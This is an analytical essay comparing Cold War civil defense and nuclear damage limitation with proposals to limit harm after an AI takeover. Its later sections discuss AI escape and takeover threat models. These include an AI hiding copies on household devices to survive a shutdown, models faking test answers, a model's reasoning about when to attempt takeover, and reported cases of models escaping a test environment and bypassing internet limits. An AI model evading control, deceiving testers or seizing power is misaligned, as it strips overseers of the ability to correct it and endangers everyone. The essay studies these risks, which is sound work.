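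Missiles on trucks and submarines are harder to locate, although Lieber and Press think drones, radar satellites and ground sensors are making this easier. They want the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid further cuts. They concede that these weapons threaten other countries' deterrents, and that many countries could protect their forces much better given time and motivation. McNamara had objected to missile defense for the same reason. Lieber and Press later warned in the Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023) that planning to hit only military targets would probably lead to a three-way arms race.

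### Whether to seek damage limitation against China

China was a more plausible target than Russia. When Glaser and Fetter (2016) studied the question, China had about 45 missiles able to reach American cities, about 20 of them in silos. They estimated a 55 to 95 percent chance that an American first strike with 10 submarine missiles would destroy all 20. The outcome therefore depended on the mobile missiles, and they expected China to be able to protect those if it spread them out in a crisis and kept them moving.

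Glaser and Fetter also asked how much damage the effort would have to prevent to matter. McNamara's analysts had assumed that it would take 200 one-megaton warheads to kill a fifth or a quarter of the Soviet population. Later calculations that included fire lowered the number to 70 for a fifth of the Soviet population, and to 40 for a fifth of Americans. Glaser and Fetter chose a range for their threshold, from ten medium-sized warheads on ten cities to the equivalent of 40 megatons.

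Far less than that can deter a country. Like earlier skeptics, Glaser and Fetter doubt that a lower expected death toll would make an American president bolder, though they agree it would matter a great deal if war came.

Glaser and Fetter nevertheless recommended giving up damage limitation. They argued that Japan and the United States could stop a Chinese conventional attack without it, and that pursuing it would push China to disperse or fire its weapons early in a crisis. Green and Long replied in 2017 that tracking mobile missiles was far more feasible than Glaser and Fetter had claimed, and that the ability would be vital to American strategy. China's buildup has since strengthened Glaser and Fetter's case. They had expected China to have slightly more than 100 long-range missiles by 2030, and the Pentagon now expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by then.

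The fifty-page article mentions civil defense in only one footnote, as something a country could try "at least in principle". Its strongest objections to damage limitation, about crisis pressure and arms racing, don't apply to basement shelters.

### How far Washington accepted vulnerability

Scholars working from declassified files now dispute the long-standing account that the United States accepted mutual vulnerability around the time of the ABM Treaty. Brendan Green and Austin Long's 2015 article "Stalking the Secure Second Strike" describes a long American effort to track Soviet submarines and mobile missiles so that the United States could destroy them. Lieber and Press note that during some periods the Navy followed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Global Security Review concludes that for seven decades the United States has always had some ability to limit damage, whatever officials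 called it.

Glaser and Fetter don't dispute that Washington tried to limit damage, but they think it was a mistake to keep trying long after there was any realistic chance of protecting the country. The remaining disagreement is about whether the programs would have worked, which can't be settled from the files. The files do make it hard to believe that Washington ever chose vulnerability as a goal, though it came closest with civilians, whose shelters it barely funded.

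### Golden Dome

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and put a few dozen interceptors in Alaska and California, mainly to defend against North Korea. It continued to rely on deterrence against Russia and China. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defense against any foreign air or missile attack, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes as a change from the previous strategy. The program is now called Golden Dome, and Congress gave it $24.4 billion that summer.

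Trump put the total cost of Golden Dome at $175 billion. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, says $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would do roughly what the order asked for. Wilkins (2026), in *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*, reports an American Enterprise Institute estimate of $3.6 trillion. These figures cover different designs and periods. The budget office priced an illustrative system because the Pentagon had published so few details.

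About 60 percent of the $1.2 trillion would go to interceptors in orbit. Scientific American reports that the design needs around 7,800 of them to counter ten missiles launched almost at once. These figures allow a rough test of Nitze's condition that adding defenses should cost less than adding the weapons to beat them. The orbital layer would cost about $720 billion, or $72 billion for each missile in the salvo. If another Chinese missile cost $200 million and the defense had to grow in proportion, the ratio of defensive to offensive cost would be 360 to 1. The marginal ratio in Kent's study was 1.3 at 70 percent survival. The comparison is crude, because missiles launched from different places are easier to handle than ten from one field, but no plausible adjustment would bring the ratio near 1.

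The Congressional Budget Office expected a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack to overwhelm the Golden Dome missile defense system, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. The system might also encourage an attacker to launch a larger strike.

The first stage is much more modest. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that Guetlein plans to link existing systems by 2028 to defend against a small attack by a rogue state or a "decapitation" strike on American leaders. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* doubts even this, saying that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defense over seventy years and that no system has yet shown it can stop a single warhead under realistic wartime conditions.

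By the end of 2026 the ambitious version of Golden Dome was in trouble. Senate appropriators had cut the next year's request from $17.5 billion to $9.4 billion, according to the Cato Institute's *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations*. Guetlein said he would not go ahead with the orbital interceptors if they proved unaffordable, and Democrats who were about to take control of Congress doubted the country needed them.

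In a joint statement in May 2025, China and Russia nonetheless accused the United States of seeking a first-strike capability and said this made arms control much harder (Liang 2025, *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*). They have an interest in saying so, but in crisis stability theory, a defense that fails against a full attack and works against a weakened one is dangerous.

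### No limits after New START

The INF Treaty ended in 2019. New START, which had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries with no binding limits (Averre 2026, *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*). Trump said he would get a better agreement that included China. China's position is that the two larger powers should reduce their stockpiles first (Georgetown Security Studies Review, *Golden Dome and a New Kind of Nuclear Arms Race*).

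Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in China in November 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard* reports that they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They did not agree on any numerical limits, and Trump said afterwards that limits would be very hard to negotiate. A promise to talk is better than nothing, but it doesn't restrict how much each side can build in the meantime.

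### Soot and famine

Research on nuclear winter revived in 2007, when Alan Robock, Owen Toon and their colleagues began running modern climate models that included oceans, seasons and a deep atmosphere. Toon had worked on the 1983 paper. In the newer models, soot that reaches the stratosphere stays there for years rather than months.

In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues used the climate results to model the main grain crops and ocean fish, and calculated how many people each country could feed. They assumed that countries would stop trading food and that people would eat some of the grain that now goes to animals.

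| Soot (million metric tons) | Weapons used | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first two rows describe wars between India and Pakistan. The last describes a war between the United States and Russia, after which crop production falls by about 90 percent within a few years. The last column is a forecast of what happens if people do very little to adapt, and it depends entirely on the first column.

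Scientists disagree about how much soot the fires would produce and how high it would rise. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fires from the 100-weapon war in detail. Their fires produced about 3.7 million tons of soot, not far from the usual estimate of 5 million. But almost all of it stayed below 12 kilometers, where rain soon removed it, so the climate barely changed. Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen objected that the team had modeled a thinly built suburb in a strong wind and stopped the fire simulation after 40 minutes. A dense Asian city would have more to burn and might produce a firestorm, which lifts smoke much higher. In 2020 a group at Lawrence Livermore, the other main weapons laboratory, found that the result did depend heavily on the amount of fuel per acre.

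Forest fires offer a partial test. In 2017, smoke from fires in British Columbia rose from about 12 to 23 kilometers over two months as sunlight heated the soot. This is good evidence that smoke rises and lingers once it is high enough, but much weaker evidence that a burning city would send it that high, which Reisner's critics have to show.

At Congress's request, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in June 2025. The committee reviewed existing models instead of running a new one, covering each step from explosions to fires, smoke, climate, crops and societies. It took the possibility of severe global effects seriously but found large gaps in knowledge at nearly every step, especially about what would burn and how high the smoke would rise. It wanted research groups to run their models on the same scenarios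 to find out why their results differ. A panel appointed by the United Nations is due to report in 2027.

So the famine estimates aren't established, and nobody has refuted them either. A planner has to decide what to do in the meantime.

### Food compared with shelters

In the largest war in the table, shelters that halved the direct deaths would save 180 million people. If famine were certain, a food program that fed a tenth of those who would otherwise go hungry would save about 530 million, roughly three times as many. The food program would still save more lives on average as long as the chance of famine was above roughly one in three. Both success rates are invented, but the comparison somewhat favors shelters, because people who survive the fallout still have to eat.

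Food isn't obviously more expensive than shelter. Kent's fallout shelters cost $22 a place in 1964, or roughly $230 today. An adult can live for a year on about 220 kilograms of grain, which costs around $55 at $250 a ton, before storage. A year's grain for every American would cost about $19 billion, though buying it quickly would push up prices and hurt poorer countries.

One year of grain wouldn't cover several failed harvests, but it would give people time to plant hardier crops, slaughter livestock that eat grain, and start producing food in other ways. Florian Jehn and colleagues estimated in 2024 that seaweed farms in the tropics could grow the equivalent of 45 percent of humanity's food needs within 9 to 14 months. The seaweed would grow, according to the model, but people might not be able to build the farms after a nuclear war.

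Food stocks have some political advantages too. They would help after a huge volcanic eruption like Tambora in 1815, which ruined harvests in Europe and North America the following year, so support for them doesn't depend on people staying frightened of war. They can also save people in countries that nobody attacked, which American shelters never could. Sagan had hoped that the fear of starving would restrain an attacker, so food stocks may carry a small moral hazard by reducing that fear, though it seems unlikely that a government would start a nuclear war because it had enough food.

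For countries likely to be targets, this is an argument for having both shelters and food, and for putting food first only if one takes the soot estimates fairly seriously. A country far from any target should clearly put food first.

### Swiss and Nordic shelters

Switzerland built the kind of shelters Kennedy's supporters wanted. Its voters put civil defense in the constitution in 1959, and a 1963 law required owners of new buildings to include shelters. The standard shelter allows about one square meter per person, filters the air, and withstands roughly 15 pounds per square inch of pressure, so it gives some protection against blast as well as fallout.

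| Country | Shelter places | Share of residents | Duty to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | about 9 million | about 100 percent | since 1963, narrower since 2012 |
| Finland | 4.8 million | about 85 percent | since the 1950s |
| Sweden | 7 million | about two-thirds | ended in 2002 |
| Norway | 2.5 million | about 45 percent | ended in 1998 |

Finland requires a shelter in new apartment buildings above 1,200 square meters. Many Finnish shelters serve as sports halls, garages or storage, and owners must be able to clear them within 72 hours. In a crisis that came with less warning, people would have to use the shelters before they were cleared.

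The Swiss spent about 167 million francs on shelters in 2006, or around 22 francs per resident. In 1985 Congress gave civil defense about 80 cents per American. The Swiss cost is noticeable but not ruinous. Owners pay most of it when they build, when a reinforced basement adds relatively little to the price, so no committee has to vote for it each year. Opponents had to change the law to stop the Swiss program, whereas Albert Thomas could stop an American one by cutting a single budget.

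The lower house of the Swiss parliament voted to drop the duty to build shelters in March 2011, days before the Fukushima nuclear accident, and then changed its mind. Large shelters proved less reliable than small ones. Lucerne turned a highway tunnel into a shelter for 20,000 people, but in a drill in 1987 the staff set up only a fraction of the bunks and had trouble closing one of the enormous doors. The city later cut the shelter's capacity to 2,000.

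Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 revived interest in shelters elsewhere. In January 2025, Norway's government proposed requiring them in large new buildings again, and a Polish law took effect that sets aside 0.3 percent of national output a year for civil protection. Estonia has required shelters in large new buildings since July 2026, and Sweden is replacing old filters and doors in its shelters. Germany had only about 480,000 shelter places left, enough for roughly one resident in 175, and in June 2025 its civil protection chief proposed quickly adding a million in tunnels, stations and garages. Switzerland charges property owners who don't build shelters a fee, which it raised at the start of 2026 from at most 800 francs a place to 1,400.

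Most of these governments are thinking about missiles and drones of the kind that hit Ukrainian cities. Basements help against those too, so the revival of shelters doesn't show that Europeans now expect to survive a nuclear war. Some of the governments are also buying food. Norway began rebuilding the grain reserves it had sold off, and Finland and Switzerland had kept theirs.

### Did powerless countries have more reason to prepare?

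A common explanation for the Swiss and Nordic programs is that small countries couldn't prevent a war between the superpowers, so they prepared to live through one. This was a good reason to build shelters, since in the earlier notation they could do almost nothing about *p* and could only spend their money on *L*. They also had no nuclear weapons, so their shelters couldn't make a first strike more tempting, and *x* was practically zero.

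A country's inability to prevent a nuclear war doesn't reliably explain whether it built shelters. Ireland was neutral and as powerless as the countries that built many shelters, but it did very little. Belgium and the Netherlands had scarcely more influence over the superpowers than Denmark or Norway, but never built shelters on the Nordic scale. The Soviet Union had a large shelter program even though it could do more than almost any other country to prevent a nuclear war.

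The timing doesn't fit this explanation well either. Sweden and Norway stopped building shelters when the danger seemed to have passed, though they had no more control over Russia than before. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, which gave both a share in the alliance's deterrent. If the explanation were right, joining should have made them less interested in shelters, but Sweden began repairing its own.

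These changes are better explained by fear of a particular neighbor, and by building codes that kept the programs going when the fear faded. Lack of power probably made it easier for the Swiss to agree on shelters, because nobody could argue, as Eisenhower's council had, that the money should go to the retaliatory force.

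## Proposals to limit harm after an AI takeover, 2020 to 2026

After the Cold War, a small group of researchers who study catastrophes that could kill everyone, such as asteroid strikes, engineered viruses and advanced AI, took up the choice between preventing a disaster and surviving one. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the work of avoiding extinction into three layers. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Some resilience already exists, because a few people live in isolated places or have stored several years of food.

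Extinction happens only if all three layers fail, so its probability is the three failure probabilities multiplied together. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of starting, a 20 percent chance of then becoming global, and a 5 percent chance of then killing everyone. The chance of extinction is 0.1 percent, and halving any of the three numbers halves that chance. The first improvements to a neglected layer are usually the cheapest, so it makes sense to spend something on each layer, as Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues recommend.

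This reasoning fits an asteroid better than an AI, because an AI that got past the earlier defenses could then search for the bunkers. The three layers also concern only extinction, so a takeover that left everyone alive but powerless would not count as a failure.

*Philanthropy to the right of boom*, by the donor advisory group Founders Pledge, made a similar case about nuclear war. "Right of boom" means after the first nuclear explosion. The group's researchers searched a database of grants and found that at most one-thirtieth of nuclear philanthropy paid for work that would help at that stage, such as keeping a small war from growing or preparing to feed survivors. They tended to include grants when in doubt, and James Acton, a nuclear policy expert they consulted, said he would be surprised if the true share was that high.

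Founders Pledge admits that neglect alone is a poor reason to fund something. It argues more convincingly that nobody knows which measures prevent nuclear war, so donors should also fund some that would help if prevention failed. Acton thought few people on either side of politics wanted to do this work. The left worries that admitting a nuclear war could be controlled would justify new weapons, and the right worries about looking like Dr. Strangelove. But the one-thirtieth figure covers only private grants, and parts of the US government do plan for a war after deterrence fails.

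### How many people a takeover would kill

The value of similar preparations for AI depends partly on what a takeover would do to people. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people alive would die on average, and there would be about a 25 percent chance of extinction. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He counts some outcomes as death that aren't literally death, such as an AI rewiring people's brains to make them approve of it.

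| Cause | Chance of extinction | Greenblatt's other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15 percent | 30 percent of people die on average |
| The takeover itself | 5 percent | 25 percent die on average, if industry hasn't killed everyone |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 4 percent | 8 percent chance of many deaths |

Industrial expansion is the largest cause of death. An AI in full control might build factories and power plants until the oceans boiled, and if it didn't care about people at all, they would die as a side effect. But Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach in space. Even a very slight wish to spare people might therefore be enough to save them.

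He puts the chance of such a wish at about 85 percent, because training might give the AI a little concern for people, or someone else with power, such as aliens it meets later, might pay it to keep people alive. He allows a 20 percent chance that a slight wish wouldn't be enough, because the AI might be impatient, be racing other AIs, or never act on the wish. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a 68 percent chance that people survive the expansion for this reason. He raises this a little because the AI might care a lot about people or might not want to expand quickly.

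The takeover itself could also kill people, because killing them might help the AI win or stay in power. A weaker AI might kill more, since it would have more trouble securing victory. Overall, Greenblatt estimates a 25 percent chance that everyone dies, and that about 35 percent of people die in the other 75 percent of cases. The expected share of people killed is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half.

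Others, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), expect nearly everyone to die. Greenblatt agrees that people would die if the AI had no reason at all to spare them, but finds it implausible that this is overwhelmingly likely.

One reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of his fruit budget on apples. An AI that likes people slightly might likewise use the Earth for something it likes more. Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for people, and that most humans are like this. He added that even people who try to do the most good overall wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

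The reply explains what the 85 percent refers to but gives little reason to believe it, since the evidence comes from humans and the question is what training does to an AI. If the figure were 20 percent, the chance that an AI's slight wish to keep people alive would save them would fall from 68 percent to 16 percent, and Greenblatt's view would be much closer to that of Yudkowsky and Soares. Nobody has a way to measure this number, a weakness it shares with Kahn's recovery times.

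Greenblatt doubts that moderate disagreements about these numbers should change what anyone does, because a takeover would be terrible even if most people survived. That seems right for prevention, but for harm limitation the causes of death matter a lot, because a measure that protects against one may not protect against another.

### Better dispositions

Lukas Finnveden's list of backup plans in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) is mostly about changing the goals a misaligned AI would have. He would much rather people built AI that does what they intend, but if they fail, he would prefer some misaligned AIs to others.

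The most direct improvement would be an AI that cares a little about people getting what they want. It could leave them a "small utopia" in the solar system and use the rest of the universe for its own purposes. Finnveden expects that the AI could use few resources to run a surveillance system that stops people from competing with it, so people would be watched permanently even in this good outcome. He would also like AIs to lack spite, meaning a desire to frustrate others for its own sake.

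One objection is that developers who can't make an AI obedient probably can't make it kind either, in which case the backup plan would fail for the same reason as the main plan. Finnveden answers that some traits may be easier to produce than others. Willingness to accept correction and shutdown may be an unnatural trait that training rarely produces, while a lack of spite may be fairly common. He doesn't expect training to give an AI the full set of human values by luck, because they are too complicated.

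Finnveden wants researchers to study how training data and methods affect a model's personality. They could compare models trained only on zero-sum games with models that also played cooperative games, to see which became more spiteful. Training a model directly on takeover scenarios is less promising because nobody can show an AI the real situation in advance, so the training may change only how it behaves in tests. As a last resort, developers could train several models in different ways and release the one with the best test results. He calls this a "hail-mary" because the models might work out what the test was for and fake their answers.

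Most of this work would also be useful for ordinary alignment research, so trying it would take little extra effort. In Greenblatt's account, though, an AI's very slight concern for people would mainly prevent deaths from industrial expansion, and the AI might still kill millions of people to take over.

### Offers and reciprocity

Offers to settle could reduce deaths from the takeover itself. Finnveden imagines a period when AIs have escaped control and have a credible chance of taking over, but people could still stop them. Both sides might then prefer a settlement to a fight.

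Whether an AI would settle depends on how much it values additional resources. Suppose it has a 50 percent chance of winning everything and otherwise gets nothing, and people offer it a guaranteed 40 percent. If twice the resources are worth twice as much to the AI, it will fight, because a 50 percent chance of everything is worth more to it than a guaranteed 40 percent. If each addition is worth less than the last, it may accept. For example, if the value of a share is its square root, the guaranteed 40 percent is worth 0.63 and the gamble is worth only 0.5, so the AI would accept anything above 25 percent. Finnveden therefore includes diminishing returns among the traits he would like AIs to have.

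Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would be more likely to accept a deal. But impatience is also one of the traits that could make it unwilling to delay its factories to save people, so making AIs impatient would help with one cause of death and make another worse.

People could also commit early, without bargaining, to taking the welfare and rights of AI systems seriously. Finnveden suggests that an AI that had absorbed a sense of justice might then treat people better later. This depends on the AI caring about fairness even when people have nothing left to trade, whereas an offer appeals to the AI's interests and so requires something to trade and some reason for each side to trust the other.

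An offer to AIs that worked would arguably prevent a takeover rather than limit the harm from one. Greenblatt doesn't count it as a takeover if AIs gain power through trades with people and mostly keep their side of the deal. Schlesinger's plan for limited nuclear strikes similarly depended on the Soviets preferring to stop, but he had a large arsenal in reserve if they refused.

### Refuges and stockpiles

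Refuges and stockpiles are the closest equivalent of fallout shelters. In Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026), George Franco, a retired Special Forces officer, calls for a new American civil defense program against AI-enabled attacks. He wants local stores of food, water, fuel and medicine, hospitals that can keep working when their computer systems are damaged, and homes with backup power and some cash. A cyberattack could hit every region at once, so each town might have to look after itself without the help that the rest of the country sends after a hurricane.

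Franco worries mainly about people using AI as a weapon, not about AIs in permanent control. His supplies could still save lives during a takeover attempt, especially one that failed. Greenblatt thinks failed attempts could kill many people, for example with a pandemic, and a family with a month's food could stay home while it was at its worst.

Stockpiles would be useless if an AI made the planet uninhabitable. The only adequate refuge might then be one the AI provided. Greenblatt mentions the possibility that an AI would destroy the biosphere but keep people alive in a shelter.

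### Losses of control that people could reverse

Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University focuses more on the period before a takeover becomes permanent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) starts from the definition of loss of control in that year's International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The paper mainly distinguishes between these two cases.

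Extremely costly cases need a plan. He divides them into adversarial cases, in which an AI deliberately undermines human control, and accidental ones, in which people lose control because systems interact too fast or because people have come to depend on them too heavily. For accidents, he wants circuit-breakers that act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. Against an adversarial AI, he wants officials to escalate deliberately and keep each measure in place until they are confident the threat is gone. He borrows the idea of an escalation ladder from Kahn and Schelling.

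| Class | Against an adversary | After an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Cutting networks, denying access to computing | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | International shutdowns across borders |

These measures cut an AI off from the data centers, networks, robots, factories and electricity it needs to operate, but that alone may not destroy it. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that hides pieces of itself on many household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the program detects that the emergency is ending, it reassembles the AI, which now has information about why its first attempt failed. A RAND researcher has proposed using a hunter AI against any AI that survives, but Gruetzemacher points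 out that the hunter would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target. Replacing the networks and computers would be much safer but enormously expensive.

Turning off the power could be a catastrophe too. Gruetzemacher thinks the most severe measures would probably affect billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care, so he wants governments to stockpile food and medicine. Suppose a shutdown would kill 500 million people and a takeover would kill 4 billion, which is roughly Greenblatt's average. A shutdown would reduce expected deaths only if there were more than a 12.5 percent chance that a takeover was under way and the shutdown would stop it. If stockpiles cut the deaths from a shutdown to 100 million, the threshold would fall to 2.5 percent. Leaders could then act on weaker evidence, but they would also be more likely to turn off the power in a false alarm.

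Gruetzemacher expects this to deter AIs as well, because an AI considering a takeover would have more reason to believe that people would carry out a shutdown. Kahn similarly argued that shelters would make American threats over Europe more credible.

Gruetzemacher has no plan for the impossible cases once control is gone, but he wants to make them rarer through security engineering. For example, robots might need regular permission from hardware that people control, and power plants might need physical shutdown switches that no hacker could bypass. He argues that people don't have to outsmart a superintelligent AI if their defenses rely on physical and mathematical limits that it can't get around.

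This leaves out the situation Finnveden and Greenblatt write about. Gruetzemacher acknowledges in a footnote that an irreversible loss of control won't always mean extinction. If Greenblatt is roughly right, billions of people might survive one, and how the AI treated them would still matter. Most of Gruetzemacher's framework is therefore closer to stopping a war after the first explosion than to helping people live under the winner.

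### What AI researchers have taken from nuclear history

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz sorts them into four subjects: the early control of a new technology, international strategy, international institutions and treaties, and domestic safety rules. Many discuss a version of the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, or controls on computer chips modeled on those on uranium.

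Civil defense and shelters don't appear in her review. Some of the 43 works may mention them, but AI researchers have borrowed mostly from the history of prevention. The closest parallel to the shelter debate is a model of technology races in which spending on safety can increase risk, because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner.

Hatz defends the analogy against critics who say AI and nuclear weapons are too different. She argues that even where the technologies have little in common, nuclear history can provide useful concepts and warnings from failed policies, and can make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The history of civil defense includes many failed policies, so by that standard it should be useful too. *Today's AI Threat*, an article from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), instead compares the threat to nuclear winter,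 in which damage spreads unpredictably through connected systems. That comparison fits Gruetzemacher's accidental cases better than a comparison with a sudden attack does.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is the best-known strategic proposal in the review. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if one country races toward an AI that could dominate the world or escape control, its rivals will sabotage the project, and that this threat should make governments hesitate to try. The rivals could start by spying and secretly corrupting the training, then openly attack the computers or power supply, and finally fire missiles at the data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this situation already exists. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the dangerous capabilities and nobody could verify that the others had stopped.

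Hendrycks and his colleagues compare their proposal for deterrence by sabotage to mutual assured destruction. They want governments to agree not to fortify data centers, much as the ABM Treaty kept both superpowers vulnerable. But sabotage is more like counterforce, because it creates the same pressure to strike early. A country with a second-strike capability can wait, whereas one relying on sabotage has to act before its rival finishes, and it may not know how close the rival is. Hendrycks and his colleagues would reduce this danger with inspections, an escalation ladder that everyone understands, and data centers far from cities.

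This plan covers only prevention. It says that if people lose control of the AI, "we cannot revert to a safer configuration", and it proposes nothing for people living under the AI afterwards.

### Prevention in late 2026

Prevention relied largely on voluntary measures. According to Small Wars Journal, President Trump signed an executive order in June creating a voluntary 30-day government review of the most advanced models before release. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. In September it paused training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI could decide when to resume. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech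 firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that six companies signed a White House accord on September 29. The accord covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but nobody can enforce it in court. A few days earlier, the United States had announced a continuing dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help if an AI escaped across a border, but the announcement set no limits on what either country could build.

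## Whether planning for an AI takeover would make one more likely

Because prevention depends so heavily on voluntary promises, preparing for its failure seems sensible. But critics of civil defense argued that preparing for a nuclear war could help cause one. The enemy might react to the preparations, a country's own leaders might take more risks, and money and attention might move away from prevention. Preparing for an AI takeover could have the same effects.

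### How much added risk a measure can justify

A program that removes a fraction *r* of the loss from a catastrophe is worth having as long as it raises the probability of the catastrophe by a relative fraction below *r*/(1 − *r*). The Gaither panel claimed in 1957 that fallout shelters would save nearly half the casualties. Shelters that effective would have been worth having even if they almost doubled the probability of war, and it is hard to believe that stocking basements with food could have raised it that much.

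Nobody has a comparable estimate for harm limitation after an AI takeover, and the benefits may be much smaller. The figures below are purely illustrative and start from a 20 percent chance of a takeover.

| Share of the loss removed | Tolerable relative rise in probability | Highest tolerable probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1 percent | 20.2 percent |
| 5 percent | 5.3 percent | about 21 percent |
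| 20 percent | 25 percent | 25 percent |
| 50 percent | 100 percent | 40 percent |

Which row applies depends partly on what people count as the loss. Suppose a plan would save half of the people a takeover would otherwise kill. Someone who counts only deaths will put *r* at 50 percent. Someone who thinks those deaths are a tenth of the loss, and humanity's permanent loss of control over its future is the rest, will put it at 5 percent. The first person can accept an extra 20 percentage points of takeover risk, and the second only one.

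Nobody can estimate the chance of a takeover to within one percentage point, so estimates won't show whether a small measure passes the test. The decision has to depend on whether there is a plausible way for it to cause a takeover.

### How Moscow saw American shelters

According to the Heritage Foundation's summary, opponents of civil defense thought that presumably only a country that wanted to start a war would care about reducing its vulnerability. Switzerland built shelters for its population without wanting to start a war, but it had no nuclear missiles, so it is a weaker counterexample for countries that could launch a nuclear attack.

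The CIA's *Soviet Reaction to the US Civil Defense Program* (1962) reviewed Soviet broadcasts, articles and official statements after Kennedy expanded the shelter program. They described the program as warmongering and as a way of getting Americans used to the idea that nuclear war was inevitable. They also called shelters useless, a claim the analysts thought was mostly for foreign audiences and might be an attempt to turn Americans against the program. Goure, in *The Soviet Civil Defense Program*, described a Soviet effort to cast doubt on American shelters while denying that the Soviet Union was building any, although it had been building them since at least 1950.

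All of this is evidence of what Soviet officials wanted foreigners to think. The CIA had little evidence of private Soviet opinion beyond the account of one returning American official, who had noticed some apprehension among Soviet individuals in late 1961.

The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) is better evidence, because it was secret and the KGB had no reason to write propaganda for its own allies. It has a section on civil defense. Intelligence officers were to watch for people clearing unneeded items out of shelters, checking the ventilation, restocking food and water, organizing mass blood drives and preparing roads for evacuation. Other signs were the closing of large museums and an unusual number of official cars parked at the White House.

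Nearly all the items on this list are sudden changes. By this standard, a basement stocked ten years ago is much less alarming than one officials are hurriedly emptying this week. The list shouldn't get too much weight, though, because the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* says that many East German documents from the same warning program read like bureaucratic exercises, even if the program may still have added to Soviet anxiety.

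A contractor's study from 1995, published in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009), found that American analysts had understated how much Soviet leaders feared a US first strike. But shelters didn't necessarily cause that fear, since the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at the Soviet Union and hardly any civil defense after the 1960s.

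The American reaction to Soviet civil defense is a useful comparison because the Soviets had the larger program. The National Security Council's *Principal Findings and Political Implications of Interagency Study of Soviet Civil Defense* (1977) estimated that more than a week of preparation would cut Soviet deaths in an American attack on economic targets from 50–70 million to 5–10 million. The memo predicted that these findings would leak, lead to demands for an American program, and affect the debate over arms control.

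Carter signed his civil defense directive eleven months later, but the budget barely changed. So a program that might have cut deaths by four-fifths or more led mainly to studies and arguments in Washington. Some of those arguments could still have hurt prevention if they made an arms control treaty harder to ratify.

### How an AI might react

This evidence transfers poorly to AI. Soviet leaders had cities and families to lose and decades of experience with the Americans. An AI might have copies of itself in several countries and no fear of death, and nobody knows what it would regard as a threat.

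An AI planning a takeover would probably have little reason to care whether families keep a month's food. Cold War shelters were alarming to the extent that they made an American attack more likely, and the closest AI equivalent is preparing to shut down power and networks. Gruetzemacher hopes that stockpiles would make a shutdown more credible and so deter an AI from trying to take over, but they might also lead it to try sooner.

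Suppose an AI thinks it has a 30 percent chance of taking over now and would have a 50 percent chance in a year. If it expects people to leave it alone, it waits. If it thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that people will shut it down first, waiting gives it less than a 30 percent chance overall, so it does better to act now. But good preparations would also make an immediate takeover less likely to succeed. If they cut the AI's chance of success now to 10 percent, it would still wait unless it thought the chance of a shutdown was above 80 percent.

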